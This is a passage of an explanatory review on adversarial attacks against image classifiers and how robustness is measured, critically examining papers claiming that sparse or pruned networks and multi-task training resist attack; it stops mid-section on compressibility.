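# Sparsity, multi-task training and the adversarial robustness of neural networks

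## What an adversarial attack is and how robustness is measured

Adversarial robustness is a machine-learning model's ability to keep giving correct answers when someone deliberately makes small changes to its input. *Sparse DNNs with Improved Adversarial Robustness* (Guo, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) claims that removing connections from a deep neural network (DNN) makes it harder to attack, but that removing too many reduces its robustness. *Multitask Learning Strengthens Adversarial Robustness* (Mao, Gupta and colleagues, 2020) claims that a network becomes harder to attack when it learns several tasks at once.

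Most of the evidence comes from networks that process images. An image classifier takes in a picture as a long list of numbers, passes the list through layers of weighted sums, and outputs one score per class. It predicts the class with the highest score. Training adjusts the weights to lower a loss, a number that measures how wrong the scores are on labelled examples. The usual loss for classifiers is cross-entropy, −log p, where p is the probability of the correct class after the softmax function converts the scores into probabilities. The training program computes the gradient of the loss, which is the direction in which the loss rises fastest, and moves the weights in the opposite direction.

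An attacker uses the same method as training, but keeps the weights fixed and changes the input to increase the loss. If a slight change makes the model get the input wrong, the changed input is called an adversarial example.

### The attacker's problem

Write x for the input, y for its correct label, δ for the change and L for the loss. The attacker wants to

maximise L(x + δ, y) subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ ε,

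where x + δ must still be a valid image. The number ε is the perturbation budget, and the double bars stand for a norm, a way of measuring how large the change is. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any one input value. The ℓ2 norm is ordinary Euclidean length. Two others turn up less often: ℓ0 counts the values that change at all, and ℓ1 adds up the sizes of the changes. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, worked with ℓ0, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ and conceded that no such measure matches human perception perfectly.

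Budgets in different norms are not interchangeable, and a network can resist an attacker limited in one norm but not an attacker limited in another. An image from CIFAR-10, a standard test set of small colour photographs in ten classes, has 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 values, each between 0 and 1. A common ℓ∞ budget is 8/255, or eight steps of an 8-bit colour channel. An attacker who uses all of it changes every value by about 0.031, which gives a total change with an ℓ2 length of about 1.7. A common ℓ2 budget on the same images is only 0.5, but the attacker may use all of it on a single value, changing that value about sixteen times as much as the ℓ∞ attacker could.

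The attacker's access to the network matters as much as the budget. A white-box attacker knows the architecture and every weight, and can compute gradients exactly. A black-box attacker can only submit inputs and read the outputs. In a transfer attack, the attacker builds adversarial examples against another network and tries them on the target. This often works because networks with different architectures tend to misclassify the same adversarial examples. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) tries to explain why they do. Accuracy can differ widely between these attacks. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017), a CIFAR-10 network trained to resist attack kept 46% accuracy against the paper's strongest white-box attacker and 64% against transfer attacks. The most demanding test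 is an adaptive attack, in which the attacker knows the defence and designs the attack to defeat it.

### How the main attacks work

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow and colleagues introduced, takes one step:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL).

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) moves every input value by exactly ε, up or down, whichever raises the loss. For a linear model such as logistic regression, this is the worst possible ℓ∞ change of that size. For a deep network it only approximates the worst change, though often well enough. With ε = 0.25 on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, FGSM raised one undefended network's error rate to 89.4%.

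Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many small steps instead of one large one. The attacker usually starts from a random point within the budget, computes the gradient, steps in the direction of its sign, clips any value that is more than ε from the original, and repeats. Mądry and colleagues restarted PGD 100,000 times on each of several images and found that the final losses were tightly clustered, with no outliers. They conjectured from this that no attack using only gradients would do much better, and that a network that withstood PGD would therefore withstand all such attacks.

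*Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) traces many of PGD's failures to its fixed step size and to the cross-entropy loss. The paper's Auto-PGD attack starts with a step size of 2ε and checks its progress at preset iterations. It halves the step size and restarts from the best point so far if fewer than three quarters of the recent steps raised the loss, or if the best loss has stalled.

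AutoAttack, from the same paper, combines four attacks: Auto-PGD on cross-entropy; Auto-PGD on a second loss, described below under gradient masking; FAB, a gradient-based attack that searches for the smallest change that causes a misclassification; and Square Attack, a black-box random search that uses no gradients. An input counts as robust only if all four fail on it. AutoAttack needs no tuning, which removes one way of accidentally overstating a defence's robustness. When Croce and Hein ran it on 49 published models, 13 had robust accuracy more than ten percentage points below the published figure.

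FGSM, PGD and AutoAttack use a fixed perturbation budget ε. For each input, they either find an adversarial example within that budget or fail to, and the model's robust accuracy at that ε is the share of inputs it still classifies correctly. DeepFool and the Carlini–Wagner attack instead search for the smallest change that alters the prediction, and return its size as a distance.

*DeepFool* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) looks for the smallest change to an input that alters a network's prediction. For a linear classifier with score f(x) = w·x + b, whose prediction flips where f crosses zero, the distance from x to that boundary is |f(x)| / ‖w‖₂, and the shortest path to it runs along w. A deep network is not linear, so DeepFool replaces it with its linear approximation at the current point, moves to the nearest boundary of that approximation, and repeats until the predicted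 class changes. It then lengthens the total change by 2% to push the point across the boundary. The procedure is greedy and may miss the smallest possible change, but on MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks it found changes about a fifth the size of those FGSM needed.

The Carlini–Wagner attack is slower and usually stronger. In its ℓ2 form the attacker picks a wrong class t and minimises

‖δ‖₂² + c · g(x + δ),

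where g is the amount by which the best-scoring other class beats t, and is zero once t wins. The first term keeps the change small and the second forces the misclassification. A binary search finds a small constant c that still produces success, and a change of variable (writing each pixel as a tanh function) keeps every pixel in its valid range. Carlini and Wagner tried seven versions of g and found a threefold difference in the size of the resulting changes between the best and the worst. Cross-entropy, the version most common in earlier work, did worst.

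### Robust accuracy and robustness curves

*Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) defines robust accuracy at ε as the probability that the model classifies an input correctly and that no change of size up to ε alters the prediction. An attack that fails on an input may have missed an adversarial example that exists, so robust accuracy measured with attacks is an upper bound on the true value. Certified accuracy is a lower bound, because it counts only the correctly classified inputs for which there is a proof that no change up to ε can alter the prediction. Almost every figure in the dispute over sparsity and multi-task training is an upper bound, and one obtained with a weak attack may be far above the true robust accuracy.

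Measuring robustness at a single ε also doesn't show how a network performs at other budgets. *Adversarial Robustness Curves* (2019) proposed plotting robustness against every budget instead. This takes little computation with an attack that returns distances, because you only need to count, for each ε, the inputs whose smallest successful change is larger than ε. Piras, Pintor and colleagues (2024) point out in *Adversarial Pruning* that one run of such an attack gives the whole curve, whereas PGD or AutoAttack needs a new run for each budget.

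The curves of two models can cross, and then the answer to "which is more robust?" depends on where one looks. Risse, Göpfert and Göpfert (2020), in *How to compare adversarial robustness of classifiers from a global perspective*, attacked four defended CIFAR-10 networks under the ℓ∞ norm. Converted from error rates, their robust accuracies were:

| Training method | ε = 1/255 | ε = 4/255 | ε = 8/255 |
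| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Adversarial training | 62% | 32% | 8% |
| Robust loss | 57% | 43% | 27% |
| Margin regularisation plus adversarial training | 58% | 37% | 16% |
| Margin regularisation for several norms at once | 46% | 26% | 9% |

Adversarial training ranks first at the smallest budget and last at the largest. The networks are small and were built to resist different attackers, so the table does not establish which method is best. It does show that the choice of ε can easily decide a comparison, and 12 of the 22 conference papers that Risse and colleagues checked reported only one value. The problem persists with larger models and better attacks. Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Frontiers*, found that moving ε away from the standard benchmark value shifted 17 CIFAR-10 defences by at least five places in the ℓ2 ranking. They also note that AutoAttack cannot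 check how far its estimate is from the worst case. Their own sets of distance-finding attacks matched or beat AutoAttack on 12 of 13 defences under ℓ2.

### Two rules behind the theory

The theoretical arguments about sparsity and multi-task training use two mathematical tools: an estimate of how much damage a small change to the input can do, and a guarantee that changes up to a certain size do no damage.

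The estimate comes from treating the loss as locally linear. For a small δ the loss changes by about ∇ₓL · δ, the gradient multiplied by the change, value by value, and summed. The largest this sum can get within the budget is ε times the dual norm of the gradient. Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues (2018), in *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension*, state the rule as

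rise in loss ≈ ε · ‖∇ₓL‖_q, with 1/p + 1/q = 1,

for an attacker limited in the ℓp norm. Against an ℓ2 attacker the relevant quantity is the ℓ2 length of the gradient. Against an ℓ∞ attacker it is the ℓ1 norm, the sum of the absolute values of all its entries.

Suppose each of the 3,072 entries of the loss gradient on a CIFAR-10 image has size 0.01. An ℓ∞ attacker with ε = 8/255 raises the loss by 8/255 × 3,072 × 0.01, or about 0.96. Random noise of the same size, with each value randomly raised or lowered, typically changes the loss by only about 0.017, because its contributions mostly cancel, whereas the attacker's all increase the loss.

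The rule is exact only for vanishingly small changes. At realistic budgets the loss surface may curve, although Simon-Gabriel and colleagues found that the linear term dominated in their experiments. The rule also describes only the loss, which can rise without making the model's answer wrong. Mao and colleagues build their theory of multi-task robustness on this rule, so both limits apply to their theory too.

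The guarantee uses the Lipschitz constant, the most a function's output can change per unit of change in its input. Call the gap between the top score and the runner-up the margin. If the difference between the top score and any other score has Lipschitz constant at most L, closing the margin takes a change of at least

margin / L,

and every smaller change leaves the prediction alone. Tsuzuku, Sato and Sugiyama (2018), in *Lipschitz-Margin Training*, turned this relation into a training method for networks with provable protection. A detail causes confusion when comparing papers. Brau and colleagues take L for the whole list of scores instead of for the difference between two of them, and must then divide by a further factor of √2 for ℓ2 or 2 for ℓ∞. Guo and colleagues use the difference, and a local constant that holds only within some radius R of the input, so their guarantee can never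 exceed R.

L is hard to compute, but multiplying the constants of the separate layers gives an upper bound for the whole network. For ℓ2, the constant of a linear layer is the largest singular value of its weight matrix (the most it can stretch any input). The bound is usually far larger than the true constant, which makes the guaranteed distance very small. A network may therefore resist attack quite well while having almost no provable protection.

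Halving all of a network's scores halves both L and the margin, so the guaranteed distance stays the same. A proof that removing connections lowers L, or a bound on L, therefore shows a gain in guaranteed robustness only if the margin does not fall by as large a factor.

### Gradient masking and adversarial training

Multiplying every score by 1,000 changes no predictions, since the highest score is still the highest. But softmax then gives the top class a probability so close to 1 that the gradient of the cross-entropy loss rounds to zero on a computer, leaving PGD with no direction to follow. This is an example of gradient masking, where a model looks robust because its gradients don't help the attack find adversarial examples that still exist.

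Croce and Hein found a published CIFAR-10 network in this condition. Its robust accuracy under Auto-PGD was about 80% with cross-entropy and 41% with their replacement loss. The replacement divides the gap between the correct class's score and the highest other score by the gap between the highest and third-highest scores, so rescaling the scores doesn't change the loss. Defensive distillation, an early defence, had worked in much the same way, by enlarging the inputs to softmax. Carlini and Wagner (2016) broke it in *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples* by shrinking those inputs again and making two other small changes to a standard attack.

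One warning sign is a gradient-free attack that beats the gradient-based ones, since an attacker with more information should do at least as well. On another of the networks that Croce and Hein tested, robust accuracy was 32% under the best gradient-based attack and 20% under the gradient-free Square Attack. The first-order rule fails in the same situation, because the loss can change a lot a short distance from x even when the gradient at x is tiny.

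Adversarial training is the standard defence, and the baseline that any other method has to improve on or combine with. Mądry and colleagues write it as a game between two optimisers:

minimise over weights θ the average of max L(θ, x + δ, y), with the maximum taken over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε.

Adversarial training runs an attack such as PGD on each batch of examples and then updates the weights on the attacked versions. An earlier form by Goodfellow and colleagues, which mixed clean and FGSM examples in equal parts, cut an MNIST network's error on FGSM examples from 89.4% to 17.9%. Each update needs its own attack, which slows training several-fold, and accuracy on unaltered inputs usually falls. The method also doesn't guarantee robustness, because the attack used in training only approximates the worst case. Mądry and colleagues found that resisting strong attacks takes a much larger network than classifying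 clean images does, which is in tension with the idea that removing connections improves robustness.

### What "sparse" can mean

Researchers use "sparsity" to mean quite different things. The most common is unstructured sparsity, usually produced by pruning, in which individual weights are zero in no fixed pattern. Piras and colleagues describe pruning as multiplying the network's weights by a mask of zeros and ones that keeps only a chosen share. At 90% sparsity, one weight in ten remains. The simplest rule removes the weights closest to zero. Designers may prune before, during or after training, with or without adversarial training, so two networks with the same sparsity may have been produced in very different ways. A fair comparison pairs a sparse network with a dense one, which has all its connections, that had the same training.

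Structured sparsity removes whole neurons, filters or other blocks. This leaves an ordinary network with fewer or narrower layers, which runs faster on standard hardware. A network with the same amount of unstructured sparsity may keep every neuron, each with fewer inputs.

Activation sparsity is sparsity in a network's signals rather than its weights, meaning that only a few units are active for any given input. Networks that use ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero, have some activation sparsity even without pruning. Guo and colleagues study both kinds of sparsity but discuss them separately, and a result about one may not hold for the other.

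A weight matrix with no zeros can also be largely redundant. It has low rank if it equals the product of two much thinner matrices, and approximately low rank if a few of its singular values are much larger than the rest. Compressibility is the broader term for how much a few neurons, filters or singular values dominate a layer, so that a designer could remove the others with little effect on the network. The term describes a network before any such removal.

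Finally, a mixture-of-experts network contains many sub-networks, called experts, and a small router that sends each input to a few of them, so most of the weights are unused on a given input. Pruning removes the same weights for every input, but here, as with activation sparsity, the parts of the network that are used depend on the input, which the attacker controls. A small change to an image might send it to a different expert.

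### What "multi-task" can mean

In joint training, one network learns several tasks at the same time. Mao and colleagues use a common design in which a shared backbone turns the image into features and a separate decoder for each task turns the features into an output, such as a depth map or a labelling of every pixel by object type. The training loss is a weighted sum of the task losses. Auxiliary-task training uses the same design, but only the main task matters to the user, and the extra tasks help shape the shared layers. In multi-task pretraining, the network learns many tasks first, and its developers then adapt it to the one they care about. By the time someone attacks it, the network may have a single output, like an ordinary classifier, and the earlier tasks affect it only through their influence on the weights.

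Attacks on models with several outputs can target one task or several. A single-task attack raises the loss of one task and ignores the others, while a multi-task attack uses one perturbation to raise the combined loss. The single-task attack is a harder test of the task it targets, because the attacker can use the whole perturbation budget on that task. A model might therefore do well against multi-task attacks while its most important output is no safer than before. Robust accuracy does not suit every output, so researchers report the error under attack for depth, and the overlap between predicted and true regions for segmentation (labelling each pixel).

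The number of tasks a network performs depends on how tasks are defined. In their theory, Mao and colleagues treat each output dimension as a task, so each pixel of a segmentation map counts as one. By that definition, an ordinary segmentation network would already perform more than 200,000 tasks on the 680 × 340 street scenes they used for training.

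## The case that sparse networks are harder to attack

Most researchers who find that sparsity protects a network train only on ordinary images, so any robustness they measure comes from the sparsity or how they produced it, not from adversarial training. Their argument starts with linear classifiers, where the smallest successful attack has an exact formula. Guo and colleagues found that sparsity makes a linear classifier more robust to ℓ∞ attacks but not to ℓ2 attacks.

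### When sparsity helps a linear classifier

A linear classifier predicts the sign of w·x. Flipping that prediction requires changing x by at least |w·x| / ‖w‖₂ in the ℓ2 norm, which is the distance DeepFool computes, or by at least |w·x| / ‖w‖₁ in the ℓ∞ norm.

Compare dense weights (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5) with sparse weights (1, 0, 0, 0). Both have an ℓ2 length of 1, but the ℓ1 norm is 2 for the dense weights and 1 for the sparse ones. How much change each classifier tolerates depends on the input:

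| Input | Weights | Score | Tolerated ℓ∞ change | Tolerated ℓ2 change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| (1, 0, 0, 0) | Dense | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| (1, 0, 0, 0) | Sparse | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| (1, 1, 1, 1) | Dense | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| (1, 1, 1, 1) | Sparse | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| (1, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5) | Dense | 1.25 | 0.625 | 1.25 |
| (1, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5) | Sparse | 1 | 1 | 1 |

For the input (1, 0, 0, 0), all the evidence is in the first feature. The dense classifier puts three quarters of its weight on the other features, which an attacker can still change, so sparsity quadruples the tolerated ℓ∞ change and doubles the tolerated ℓ2 change. For (1, 1, 1, 1), the evidence is spread evenly and the sparse classifier uses only a quarter of it. Sparsity then leaves the ℓ∞ tolerance unchanged and halves the ℓ2 tolerance. The last input has one strong feature and three weaker ones, and sparsity increases its ℓ∞ tolerance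 but reduces its ℓ2 tolerance.

Guo and colleagues prove a general version for two equally common classes and a classifier that is equally accurate, with accuracy t, on both. Let μ₊ and μ₋ be the average correctly classified inputs of the two classes. The average ℓ2 distance to the decision boundary, counting misclassified inputs as zero, is

(t/2) · w·(μ₊ − μ₋) / ‖w‖₂,

and the robust accuracy against an ℓ∞ attacker is at most

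(t/2) · w·(μ₊ − μ₋) / (ε‖w‖₁).

The ℓ2 expression is largest when w points along the difference between the two averages, so the best weights are as dense as that difference. The ℓ∞ expression is largest when all the weight is on the one feature where the averages differ most. But the ℓ∞ result is only an upper limit on robust accuracy, so a sparser w can raise the limit without raising the accuracy.

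Their experiments showed the predicted pattern. They trained linear classifiers on MNIST digits, some to tell 1 from 7 and others to recognise all ten digits. They then removed the smallest third of the remaining weights, retrained, and repeated this sixteen times. Accuracy under FGSM with ε = 0.1 rose as the weights became sparser, then fell once so few were left that accuracy on unaltered digits dropped too. The ℓ2 distance stayed level or shrank. For the 1-versus-7 classifiers, it fell slightly after the first round, from 2.010 to 2.001 as measured with DeepFool.

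### The theorem for deep networks

For networks with ReLU units, Guo and colleagues claim more: that sparsity helps against both kinds of attacker. Their theorem concerns L, the local Lipschitz constant in the margin / L guarantee. Suppose that each weight in hidden layer j is deleted at random with probability αⱼ, independently of the others. Then, averaged over the deletions,

L ≤ c · (1 − η),

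where c depends on the weights before deletion and η grows with every αⱼ. More sparsity gives a smaller bound on L, and so apparently a larger guaranteed distance.

The size of the reduction depends on η. In the proof, the bound on L is the product, over all layers, of the most that each weight matrix can stretch its input and a factor for the ReLU units. That factor is 1 if at least one unit in the layer is on and 0 if every unit is off, so switching off even 99% of a layer leaves it at 1. The product drops to zero only when the whole last hidden layer is off, and η is a lower limit on the probability of that.

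This probability is negligible in any network of ordinary size. LeNet-300-100, which the paper uses in its experiments, has 100 units in its last hidden layer, each with 300 incoming connections. If 90% of the connections are removed, the chance that a given unit loses all 300 is 0.9³⁰⁰, or about 2 in 100 trillion, and the theorem requires all 100 units to be off at once. A unit can also be off because its weighted input is negative, but even if each unit were off half the time, independently of the rest, the chance of all 100 being off would be less than 1 in 10³⁰. The bound at 90% sparsity is therefore practically the same as the bound for the dense network.

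The bound falls only when the last hidden layer is off, and the network is then useless as a classifier. Because the theorem leaves out bias terms, every class gets a score of zero. L is small because the network ignores its input, but the margin is also zero. The theorem doesn't control the margin when the layer is on either, and deleting weights tends to shrink a network's scores.

The theorem doesn't use the fact that a matrix stretches its input less once most of its entries are deleted, since c depends on the weights before deletion. An argument that did use this fact would have the same problem with the margin. In practice developers also retrain after pruning, which changes the surviving weights. So the theorem gives almost no reason to expect sparse networks to be more robust, and the claim has to rest on experiments.

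### Pruned networks on MNIST and CIFAR-10

Guo and colleagues pruned four kinds of network, ten copies of each. On MNIST they used LeNet-300-100, which has two fully connected hidden layers, and LeNet-5, a small convolutional network. On CIFAR-10 they used a 14-layer VGG-style network, which is a plain stack of convolutions, and a 32-layer ResNet, whose shortcut connections carry signals past some of its layers. The unpruned networks had about 93% accuracy on CIFAR-10. They attacked the networks with FGSM, a version of FGSM that starts with a random step, DeepFool and the ℓ2 Carlini–Wagner attack, but not with PGD.

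All four kinds of network became more robust as pruning increased, with higher accuracy under the ℓ∞ attacks and a larger average distance under the ℓ2 attacks. Robustness fell again past some level of sparsity. Unlike the linear classifiers, these networks showed a rise in ℓ2 distance, which neither the linear theory nor the ReLU theorem explains.

The comparison between dense and pruned networks is not quite even, though, because each series of pruned networks started from a dense one and went through further rounds of training that the dense one did not get. The MNIST networks had trained until their loss stopped falling, so the extra training is less likely to explain the whole difference. Retraining a dense network for just as long, without pruning it, would have settled the question.

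Their experiment on activation sparsity is a cleaner comparison. They left all the weights in place and added to the training loss a penalty on the sum of the absolute activations, which drives many units to zero. In the table, sparsity is the share of units feeding the last layer that are zero, and the first row for each network is the version without the penalty.

| Network | Inactive units | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under FGSM | Average DeepFool distance |
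| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LeNet-300-100 | 45% | 98.2% | 28.6% | 1.32 |
| LeNet-300-100 | 76% | 98.3% | 39.9% | 1.59 |
| LeNet-300-100 | 95% | 98.0% | 21.0% | 1.14 |
| LeNet-5 | 51% | 99.1% | 73.9% | 2.78 |
| LeNet-5 | 97.5% | 99.2% | 77.3% | 3.17 |
| LeNet-5 | 99.6% | 99.1% | 67.4% | 2.08 |

LeNet-300-100 gained 11 points, far more than the spread of about one point between copies. But the best level of sparsity differs a lot between the two networks. At 95%, LeNet-300-100 is worse than the version without the penalty, while LeNet-5 is still better at 97.5%. A designer couldn't assume that a safe level for one network is safe for another. The penalty also shrinks the activations that stay above zero, so some of the gain may come from smaller activations rather than fewer of them.

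Clean accuracy barely changes in this table. LeNet-5 loses a tenth of a point between its best and worst versions, while its accuracy under FGSM drops ten points, so a developer who checked only clean accuracy would miss the loss of robustness. Guo and colleagues found the same with two heavily pruned networks from earlier work on compression. A LeNet-5 with 99.1% of its weights removed had 67.9% accuracy under FGSM, against 78.9% for its dense counterpart, and its average DeepFool distance was 36% shorter. Because of such cases, they warn against "over-pruning".

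The other network, a LeNet-300-100 with 98.2% of its weights removed, was more accurate under FGSM than the dense network (38.2% against 26.6%), but its average DeepFool distance was a fifth shorter. Pruning had made it harder to attack in one norm and easier in the other, much as it does with a linear classifier, so testing with FGSM alone would have shown only the improvement.

Early experiments gave conflicting results on whether pruning makes networks more or less robust. In *Relationship between Model Compression and Adversarial Robustness*, a review, Pavlitska, Grolig and Zöllner (2023) describe a 2018 study by Wang and colleagues, who also removed the smallest weights from normally trained networks. The pruned networks did worse than the originals under FGSM, and neither withstood PGD. According to the review, the study remained unpublished because it had too little evidence.

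In *Correlation Analysis between the Robustness of Sparse Neural Networks*, Ben Amor, Stier and Granitzer (2021) tested a situation closer to the ReLU theorem's, because they deleted weights at random. They pruned a small fully connected MNIST network in 20 steps, with retraining, and measured the smallest FGSM step that made it misclassify. That step shrank as they removed connections, with a rank correlation of 0.66 between the number of weights and the size of the step. Random deletion therefore made the network easier to attack, which is the opposite of what the theorem seems to imply.

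Ben Amor and colleagues also trained 600 networks that were sparse from the start, with wiring patterns taken from 100 random graphs. Networks built from denser graphs tended to make slightly more errors under FGSM at ε = 0.1 (a correlation of 0.32), which favours sparsity. But networks with more weights took larger FGSM steps to fool and made fewer errors when the attacker could change a single pixel, which favours size. The researchers say these results are too inconsistent for strong conclusions. I don't think the results support either side, though they suggest that which connections are missing matters as well as how many.

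### Removing filters and layers

Jordao and Pedrini (2021), in *On the Effect of Pruning on Adversarial Robustness*, removed whole filters and layers rather than individual weights. They argue that this is a defence in its own right, and that it takes less computation than adversarial training because it needs only clean images. They pruned three CIFAR-10 networks once, fine-tuned them for 200 epochs (passes through the training images) and tested them with FGSM at 8/255. Their other tests used blur, contrast changes and a black square over the middle of the image. These changes make images harder to recognise, but an attacker does not tailor them to the network.

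The changes in accuracy under FGSM, in percentage points, were small and mostly positive:

| Network | Filters removed | Layers removed | Both removed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ResNet56 | +3.68 | +3.20 | +0.36 |
| MobileNetV2 | +0.64 | +1.44 | +1.05 |
| VGG16 | −2.21 | not tested | not tested |

The largest gain was ResNet56's, from 21.6% to 25.3% accuracy, so the pruned network still misclassified about three in four images under FGSM, a single-step attack. Pruning made VGG16 easier to attack. Jordao and Pedrini still describe pruning as effective for VGG16 because they average its FGSM result with its clean accuracy and its results on the other tests, including a 4.86-point gain on the black-square test.

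Fine-tuning again raises the question of whether the comparison is fair. The paper partly answers it by also training the pruned ResNet56 design from random weights. With as many epochs as the original network, it gained 3.64 points under FGSM, almost the same as with fine-tuning, so the gain does not depend on extra training. With twice as many epochs, however, it gained only 1.64 points. This two-point drop is more than half of the 3.64-point gain, and the tables give no spread across repeated runs.

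In another experiment, they removed one filter at a time, without retraining the rest of the network, and counted how often accuracy under FGSM rose. It rose for about 80% of the filters with a loss of at most one point of clean accuracy, but for only 8% with no loss. Because they counted any increase, however small, this shows that slight gains are easy to find, but not that they add up to a large one.

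They present attacks transferred between networks as further support. The pruned ResNet56 had 32.7% accuracy against FGSM images made on the unpruned version, compared with 25.3% against images made on itself. But the attacks transferred about as badly in the other direction, with the unpruned network having 33.9% accuracy against images made on the pruned one. Adversarial examples usually lose some strength when used against a different network, and pruning has only made the two networks different.

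Pavlitska and colleagues give more weight to the positive results of Guo and of Jordao and Pedrini than to the negative ones, because the positive results cover more networks and attacks. They also point out that neither paper tested PGD, which makes the findings hard to compare with the rest of the literature.

### Sparse projections with exact certificates

The more recent *Sparse Representations Improve Adversarial Robustness of Neural Network Classifiers* (Steunou, Druilhe and Saue, 2025) does include PGD. It puts the sparsity in a fixed first layer. Principal component analysis (PCA) describes each image by its coordinates along the directions in which the training images vary most, and each direction normally has a nonzero coefficient for every pixel. Sparse PCA sets most of these coefficients to zero; about 5% remained in the MNIST experiments. The classifier receives only the coordinates.

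If that classifier is linear, with weights u on the coordinates, and W is the matrix that computes the coordinates, then its effective weights on the pixels are Wᵀu. The prediction is certain to survive any change smaller than

margin / ‖Wᵀu‖₁ under ℓ∞, or margin / ‖Wᵀu‖₂ under ℓ2.

These are the formulas from the four-feature example, with Wᵀu in place of w. They are exact, and computing them doesn't require running an attack. Steunou and colleagues argue that zeros in W shrink both denominators. This is plausible for ℓ∞, for the reason shown in the example, but for ℓ2 it doesn't follow from their own definitions. They bound the ℓ2 denominator by the length of u times the largest singular value of W. In ordinary PCA the rows of W are perpendicular and have length 1, so that singular value is exactly 1. Their sparse version also gives every row length 1, which makes the largest singular value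 at least 1, so sparsity can't lower the bound. As with the linear classifiers, the theory supports a benefit only under ℓ∞, and only if the margin doesn't shrink too much, which they acknowledge.

The experiments added a small nonlinear network after the projection, so the exact certificates don't cover the networks tested. The attacks were FGSM, PGD with 40 steps, a variant of PGD with momentum, and the gradient-free Square Attack with 5,000 queries. On MNIST under ℓ∞ FGSM at ε = 0.1, accuracy was above 95% with sparse PCA and below 80% with ordinary PCA. At ε = 0.2, it was around 70% with sparse PCA and close to chance with ordinary PCA, and the gap was wider under PGD. Sparse PCA also did better at telling aeroplanes from frogs in greyscale CIFAR-10 images. Under the Square Attack, its advantage was slight.

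The ℓ2 results also favour sparse PCA, mainly on the aeroplanes and frogs. But the perturbation budgets went no higher than 0.20 in either norm, which is a mild test under ℓ2. Guo's dense LeNet-300-100 misclassified MNIST digits only after an average ℓ2 change of 1.32.

Both versions used the same classifier and number of coordinates and were trained for 20 epochs, so this is a fair test of sparse against dense projections. But it doesn't include a network that takes the pixels directly as input, so the results don't show whether adding a sparse projection to an ordinary network would make it harder to attack.

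### Choosing which weights to keep

Two papers from 2026 study very different kinds of sparse network, and only one bears on adversarial examples. In the other, *Robustness in sparse artificial neural networks trained with adaptive topology*, Sulyok, Palla and colleagues (2026) trained networks with 99% of the connections missing in three layers, and rewired them after every epoch by dropping weak connections and adding new ones. The abstract lists "adversarial attack" among the tests, but the attack is on the network's weights, and the input images were not altered. Removing the strongest connections first cut accuracy to its minimum after a few per cent were gone, whereas removing the weakest first did little harm until about 80% were gone. The paper tests how well a sparse network survives damage, without a dense network for comparison, and is not evidence that sparse networks resist adversarial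 examples.

Sazdar, Tavassolipour and Hosseini (2026), in *Domain-Aware Pruning*, report accuracy gains of up to 34 percentage points under PGD attacks. They wanted a network that copes with unfamiliar kinds of image. They froze the weights of a ResNet-50 trained on several domains, such as photographs, cartoons and sketches, then trained a mask that keeps or drops each weight. The method compares the gradients that different domains produce for a weight, and is more likely to keep the weight if the gradients have the same sign than if they conflict.

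They attacked the network with 80% of its weights removed, and the dense original, using FGSM and PGD on two collections: PACS, with seven classes, and OfficeHome, with 65. PGD took five steps at the two smallest budgets and ten at the others. Accuracy under PGD on images from the training domains was:

| ℓ∞ budget | PACS, dense | PACS, 80% sparse | OfficeHome, dense | OfficeHome, 80% sparse |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
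| No attack | 96.0% | 96.2% | 82.0% | 78.3% |
| 0.5/255 | 81.0% | 91.4% | 56.2% | 66.3% |
| 1/255 | 65.0% | 85.0% | 39.2% | 54.6% |
| 2/255 | 35.5% | 69.3% | 19.1% | 34.5% |
| 4/255 | 15.7% | 40.7% | 8.0% | 15.2% |
| 8/255 | 5.7% | 12.4% | 2.5% | 4.1% |

At an attack budget of 2/255, the sparse network's accuracy on PACS is almost double the dense network's. On OfficeHome it is 15 points more accurate under attack, despite being almost four points less accurate on clean images. At 8/255, the usual budget for CIFAR-10, both networks misclassify nearly every image. On images from a domain held out of training, the sparse network's advantage at 2/255 was 22 points on PACS and 8 on OfficeHome, but at 8/255 the two networks differed by less than half a point.

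The same experiment shows that accuracy under FGSM is a poor measure of robustness. At 8/255, the dense PACS network had 65.1% accuracy under FGSM but 5.7% under ten-step PGD. Gains of a few points under FGSM alone, like those for ResNet56, could easily disappear under PGD. Ten steps is also a short run for PGD, and Sazdar and colleagues did not use AutoAttack or any gradient-free attack, so gradient masking remains possible.

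The dense baseline is closer to the sparse network here than in the other pruning studies because the surviving weights are identical in both, so retraining can't have changed them. But learning the mask is also a form of training. It ran for 100,000 steps on the training images, with weights randomly dropping in and out, and the dense network had no equivalent training.

Sazdar and colleagues remove the weights on which domains disagree. They suggest that attackers exploit these same weights and that removing them makes the loss smoother. They measured neither effect, and they note that disagreement between domains is different from sensitivity to the input. They also trained masks without the domain comparison, but compared those networks only on clean images. Attacking those networks would show whether the protection comes from sparsity in general or from this choice of weights.

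## The case that structured sparsity makes networks easier to attack

Developers who plan to prune whole neurons or filters sometimes make the network compressible first, by training it to concentrate most of each layer's weight in a few of them. Barsbey, Şimşekli and colleagues (2025) argue in *On the Interaction of Compressibility and Adversarial Robustness* that this concentration makes a network easier to attack, even before pruning. They mostly compare unpruned networks, which separates the effect of concentration from the effect of pruning.

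### How concentration amplifies a small change

The singular values of a layer's weight matrix W are the factors by which W stretches inputs along a set of perpendicular directions. The Frobenius norm measures the overall size of the weights. It is the square root of the sum of the squared weights, or equivalently of the squared singular values. Two layers can therefore have the same Frobenius norm even if one stretches every direction a little and the other stretches a single direction a lot.

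Take three diagonal 4×4 matrices, a clean input x = (1, 1, 1, 1) and a perturbation δ = (0.5, 0, 0, 0):

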